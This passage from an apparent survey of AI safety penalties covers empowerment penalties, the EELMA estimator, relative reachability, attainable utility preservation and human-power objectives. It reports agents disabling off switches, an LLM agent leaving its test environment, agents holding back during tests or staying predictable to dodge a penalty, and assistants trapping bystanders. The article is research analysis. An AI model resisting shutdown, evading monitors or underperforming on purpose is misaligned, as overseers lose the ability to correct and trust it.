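|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 100 | 12.0 |
| Trained for points only | 164 | 29.7 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 106 | 27.7 |
| Adjusted after training, half strength | 96 | 15.6 |
| Adjusted after training, full strength | 88 | 11.9 |

The artificial conscience removed about 90% of the excess power over random play while losing only 7% of the points. Pushing power below the level of random play lost far more points, and with the conscience at full strength the agent scored no better than chance. The first result is encouraging for penalties on power in general, but the conscience also penalized immoral and harmful actions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing power. The conscience also relied on human labels to treat taking over a city as more important than switching on a lamp, and an empowerment penalty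 has no such information.

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies teams of agents and penalizes each agent for the power its teammates hold over it. An agent may accept a slightly lower reward to avoid depending on a partner that could ruin the task. According to the paper, the penalty has to apply in every state. If it applied only at the start, then as soon as one agent failed, the agents would go back to brittle assembly lines that concentrate power. The 2016 penalty already applies at every step, but it targets the agent's own power, so these results don't test it.

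### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

A penalty for modern AI systems would also need a way to estimate empowerment from text. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, introduced the first such method, EELMA, which works from transcripts of what an agent saw and did:

1. A neural network turns each observation and action into a short list of numbers, so that different wordings of the same situation end up close together.
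2. The method learns to pick out the observation that really came later from a batch of unrelated ones, using only the current observation.
3. It learns to do the same using the current observation and the agent's action.
4. The average improvement from knowing the action is the estimate, in bits.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on small text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values by counting. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. A penalty also requires the estimates to be the right size, and EELMA was less reliable at this. When another model reworded the descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi, the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295.

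In the test most relevant to safety, the agent had to log in to the administration page of a simulated online shop with a username and password it found on another page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Valid login entries had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure is an estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, partly because there were only 22 invalid username entries. EELMA identified a moment when an agent gained access, without any input indicating that logging in was important.

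The estimate can also go wrong, as in a test by Song and colleagues, who ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on customer-service tasks that required software tools. On airline tasks, larger models had higher empowerment and did better. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, smaller models had higher estimated empowerment. The smaller models made up many different invalid tool calls, and each produced a different error message. This is the notebook problem in a real test, since the error messages recorded what the agent had done without giving it any useful control.

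The link with ability was also uneven on web-browsing tasks. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four types of website, but only 0.39 across all models and websites together. A Qwen model did badly on a simulated copy of Reddit but had fairly high estimated empowerment. In 43 of 106 attempts, it had left the test environment and visited outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the high estimate as a distortion because the outside browsing had nothing to do with the task. For a safety monitor, the same estimate would be a success, because an agent that leaves its test environment has gained influence that nobody meant it to have.

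These models are old by the standards of late 2026; the newest, OpenAI's o3, came out in April 2025. Current agents work for much longer and rarely fail as often as these models did on the retail tasks, so the ratio of useful to false signals may be different.

### Influence held in reserve

EELMA measures effective empowerment, so it can miss the unused abilities that the 2016 proposal was meant to limit. An agent that always carries the bucket of water carefully across the room has no effective empowerment over whether the electronics get wet, even though it could spill the water on them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that empowerment itself doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

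Using effective empowerment as a penalty would create a worse problem, because effective empowerment is zero for any agent that always takes the same action in a given state. An agent could therefore avoid the whole penalty by being predictable. One that always cuts the power to a million homes would get the same zero penalty as one that never does.

Song and colleagues also calculated the maximum possible empowerment in their small games. As they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below that maximum, because the models struggled to use the options they had. A low estimate can therefore mean that an agent isn't yet good enough to use its access, and a more capable model with the same access could do much more.

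Testing an agent on many goals would narrow this gap, because the agent would have to use more of its abilities. Song and colleagues did this to collect varied transcripts. A developer could run an agent on thousands of goals in a sealed test environment, estimate its influence across all of them, and base the penalty on that estimate. The estimate would still be too low for an agent that deliberately held back during the tests.

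## Alternatives: preserving options and protecting human power

An empowerment penalty adds up all of an agent's options, so options the agent creates can offset options it destroys. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoid this by comparing particular states or goals one at a time. More recent proposals measure what people can do instead of what the agent can do.

### Comparing states and goals one by one

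Relative reachability starts from how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γᵣᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, and γᵣ is a discount rate. At γᵣ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of zero. If γᵣ is exactly 1, distance stops mattering and only permanent losses count. With s as the present state and s′ as the baseline, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

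d(s; s′) = average over y of max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y))

When the agent in the sushi restaurant swaps the sushi for a vase, it can no longer reach four states but can now reach four others. If those are the only eight states and γᵣ = 1, the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5, although the agent's empowerment hasn't changed.

Averaging over states also makes the penalty grow with the damage. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this penalty with a simpler measure, *unreachability*, which depends only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Unreachability reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the rest.

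*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) compares goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns how much reward it could earn under each. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), write the agent's reward as

r(s, a) − λ · average over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ weights the penalty, as β does. Suppose an action raises the reward the agent could expect under one goal from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers it under another from 0.7 to 0.3. The total stays at 1.2, but each expected reward changes by 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4λ.

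### Interference and offsetting

Both measures need a baseline, and a bad choice can make the agent behave strangely. In Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld version of the sushi restaurant, the agent only has to walk to a goal square, and touching the sushi doesn't get it there any faster. But once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, which is called *interference*.

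The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, most versions of the penalty let an agent that has saved the vase and collected its reward reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

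Under the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which resets at every step, the agent is penalized once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase stays intact for a while, and by the time it breaks, the breakage has become part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one with the action and one without it, in which the agent does nothing further.

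### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues trained simple agents in these two gridworlds and two others. In the third, the quickest way to the goal permanently traps a box in a corner. In the fourth, an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

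| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Unreachability, inaction, γᵣ = 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability, decreases only, inaction, γᵣ = 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, any change, inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability or AUP, stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | No result |

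With the inaction baseline, penalizing only decreases let the agent disable the off switch, the problem Turner raises in his thesis. Penalizing any change prevented this but also led the agent to put the vase back on the belt. No combination with results in all four gridworlds passed every test.

Krakovna and colleagues had no off-switch result for the stepwise baseline because their simulation method didn't work in that gridworld. In Turner's tests of AUP, an agent that compared its options only one step ahead still disabled the switch. Waiting one step would still have left it time to disable the switch, so waiting and disabling it immediately looked almost the same. Comparing the options several steps ahead solved the problem.

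These results also depended on a well-chosen β. For each penalty and gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values and kept the one that did best on a hidden score measuring what the designers wanted. Designers outside the laboratory have no such score to help them choose β.

Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by several of the same researchers, argued against the stepwise baseline. In one example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the agent has no reason to close it. The paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the episode, so that closing the door reduces the penalty.

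But closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, because the agent undoes an effect of its own action. We want the agent to close the door but not to undo its rescue of the vase, and the penalty alone doesn't distinguish the two. "Doing nothing" can be a bad baseline for other reasons too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. If the baseline is a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

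### How AUP became a penalty on power

Turner's original 2018 version of AUP already penalized gains as well as losses. This gave good results, but he had no clear theoretical reason for it until he later found one in the idea of power. If the auxiliary goals are random, the average reward the agent could attain across them is roughly its POWER, apart from scaling. AUP's penalty is the average size of the changes in attainable reward, which can't be smaller than the change in the average. An action that greatly increases the agent's POWER therefore always carries a large penalty.

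Turner conjectured that agents with the wrong goals tend to cause catastrophes because those goals give them reasons to seek power. He therefore came to think of AUP as a rule that an agent should do its task without gaining power. An agent that makes paperclips under this rule might make production slightly more efficient, but it wouldn't build many factories or copy itself.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is close to the empowerment penalty proposed in 2016, but AUP penalizes a change in power when it happens, while the empowerment penalty continues for as long as the agent has the power. An agent that starts out in control of an electricity grid would receive no penalty under AUP for keeping that control. However, AUP also penalizes losses of power, so the agent can't lower its penalty by destroying things or shutting itself down.

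### Testing AUP in a larger world

The gridworlds had only dozens of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP in SafeLife, a game that has billions of states and is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain patterns. Its reward ignored the green patterns already on the grid, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those patterns.

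The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each observation into a single number. This number was the only auxiliary reward, because random goals over whole observations would have been too hard to learn in a world this large. The agent spent a million steps learning to increase the number, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

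| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, even one meaningless goal helped. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder, so a single goal can stand in for the rest. However, they scored the agents in the agents' training environments. In another experiment, every episode took place in a new environment, and the improvement was smaller. One version of AUP had a side-effect score of 3.95, compared with 5.04 without a penalty, for about the same reward.

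The choice of auxiliary goals made a large difference. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random function of the observation, AUP did little on three of the tasks but still halved side effects on the fourth. Adding goals had helped in the gridworlds but hurt in SafeLife, where average reward in the easy task fell from 30.9 with one goal to 0.2 with eight. They could not explain why.

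The agent was also sensitive to the scale of the penalty. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced its reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at λ = 5 it earned nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) generalizes AUP by replacing the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller language models. It also adjusts λ during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen level. Overman and Bayati note that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

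### Making human power the goal

A designer can have an AI protect or increase people's power instead of limiting the AI's own. *AvE* (2020) describes an assistant that raises a simulated person's empowerment without trying to guess the person's goal. For example, if blocks trap the person in a corner, the assistant can move one to give them more places to go, whatever their goal is.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a different measure for the AI to increase. A person's power, in bits, is

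W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over possible goals g

V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable options, which Heitzig and Potham set to 2 in their experiment. A choice between two certain outcomes gives W = log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as empowerment. If the person instead chooses between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in all, their empowerment is still one bit, because the choice of coin determines which pair the outcome comes from. But they can achieve each outcome only half the time, so with ζ = 2, W = log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0.

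The measure also accounts for human mistakes. Too many options make people more likely to choose badly, yet an AI that maximized a person's empowerment would offer as many as possible. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β here measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. The model also assumes people expect the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out, which gives the AI a reason to make clear commitments, such as labelling its buttons.

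Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people by having the AI keep the sum of 1/2^W across them low, where W is each person's power in bits. Someone with one bit of power adds 1/2 to this sum, and someone with zero bits adds 1. Taking away a person's last two-way choice therefore raises the sum by 1/2, and giving more options to another person who already has at least one bit can never fully make up for it.

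The AI maximizes this measure *softly*, meaning it usually chooses better actions but not always the best one. At the setting Heitzig and Potham used in their experiment, an action with a value of −1 is 32 times as likely as one with a value of −2. They hope that maximizing softly will reduce the harm if their measure misses something important about power.

A test of the idea used one small gridworld with a robot and a simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The measure can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but the test involved only one person and no conflict over power.

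Heitzig and Potham's analysis of other situations is less reassuring. A robot that does research for people might gain more power than they do, because it might understand findings that they can't use. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, since destruction would permanently end its help. It might even disable its pause button if it judged itself very useful to people. An empowerment penalty would discourage the robot from gaining power or disabling either button.

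### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that empowers one person can take power from another. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained an assistant to help one simulated person, the user, while another, the bystander, moved around the same grid. Both could reach the goal and stand on it together, so they weren't competing. The assistant estimated the user's effective empowerment by assuming that the user moved at random.

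In one layout, the assistant pushed a box out of the user's way and into a hallway, trapping the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the layout by moving the goal and a key, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In another gridworld, the assistant learned to freeze the bystander for four steps. Three other measures of the user's options led to similar results.

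Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward than with the original assistant. Heitzig and Potham's rule gives more weight to people with little power than a plain sum does, but their experiment doesn't show whether that would produce a better compromise.

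Yang and colleagues designed their layouts with narrow passages and started the user in a corner, so 106 out of 110 isn't an estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. But the experiments show that limiting an assistant's abilities may not protect other people. When the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less but disempowered the bystander about as much.

An AI might be able to reduce a person's power through advice alone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models this with a person who relies on an AI's advice more over time, like a driver who follows directions until they can no longer find the way alone. Oberman defines the person's power as the value they can still guarantee whatever the AI says. In his worked example, an AI that seeks approval gains from building up reliance when sessions last sixteen rounds, but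 not when they last fifteen.

### Where the three positions disagree

The bucket of water example shows how the measures differ in treating potential and actual change. An empowerment penalty applies for as long as the robot has the bucket near the electronics, even if it never spills any water. AUP penalizes the robot when it gains the ability to wet the electronics. Relative reachability, if it counts only permanent losses, adds no penalty until the robot does lasting damage.

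Supporters of human power also disagree about whether to count influence an AI may never use. Heitzig and Potham calculate what people can achieve from what the AI is likely to do, although fear of the AI can also change how people act. Oberman counts an AI's ability to steer someone even if the AI never uses that ability. His approach seems safer when we don't trust the AI, but it treats a helpful adviser as a threat.

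Researchers also disagree about whether a measure can ignore human values. The best evidence that it can comes from SafeLife, where using a goal with no human meaning protected patterns that people cared about. But SafeLife's score treats similar patterns as equally important, so it doesn't test whether a measure based on random goals would distinguish a desk lamp from a button that cuts the power to a million homes. Heitzig and Potham's AI doesn't need to know what each person wants, but it does need a model of who counts as a person, what goals people might have and how they make decisions. If that model is wrong, the AI could take power from people while calculating that it had helped them.

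The positions also differ on whose options count. The button adds at most one bit to the AI's empowerment, but a blackout would take options from a million households. A measure of human power could include each household's loss. A penalty on the AI's own power can still work when the AI misunderstands people, because calculating it doesn't require predicting what they could do.
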